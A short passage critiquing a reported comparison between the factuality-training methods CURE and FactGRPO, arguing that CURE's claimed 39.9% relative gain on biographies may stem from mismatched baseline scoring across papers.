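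Liu and Wang mainly compare CURE with FactGRPO, which they call L2RF. Their largest reported gain, a relative 39.9% on biographies, compares CURE's accuracy of 65.9% with 47.1% for FactGRPO. They took the second figure from the FactGRPO paper, where the untrained Llama model scored 25.9%. In Liu and Wang's tests, the same untrained model scored 45.7%. Compared with the untrained model's score in the same paper, FactGRPO gained 21.2 percentage points and CURE gained 20.2, so CURE's lead may come entirely from differences in scoring.
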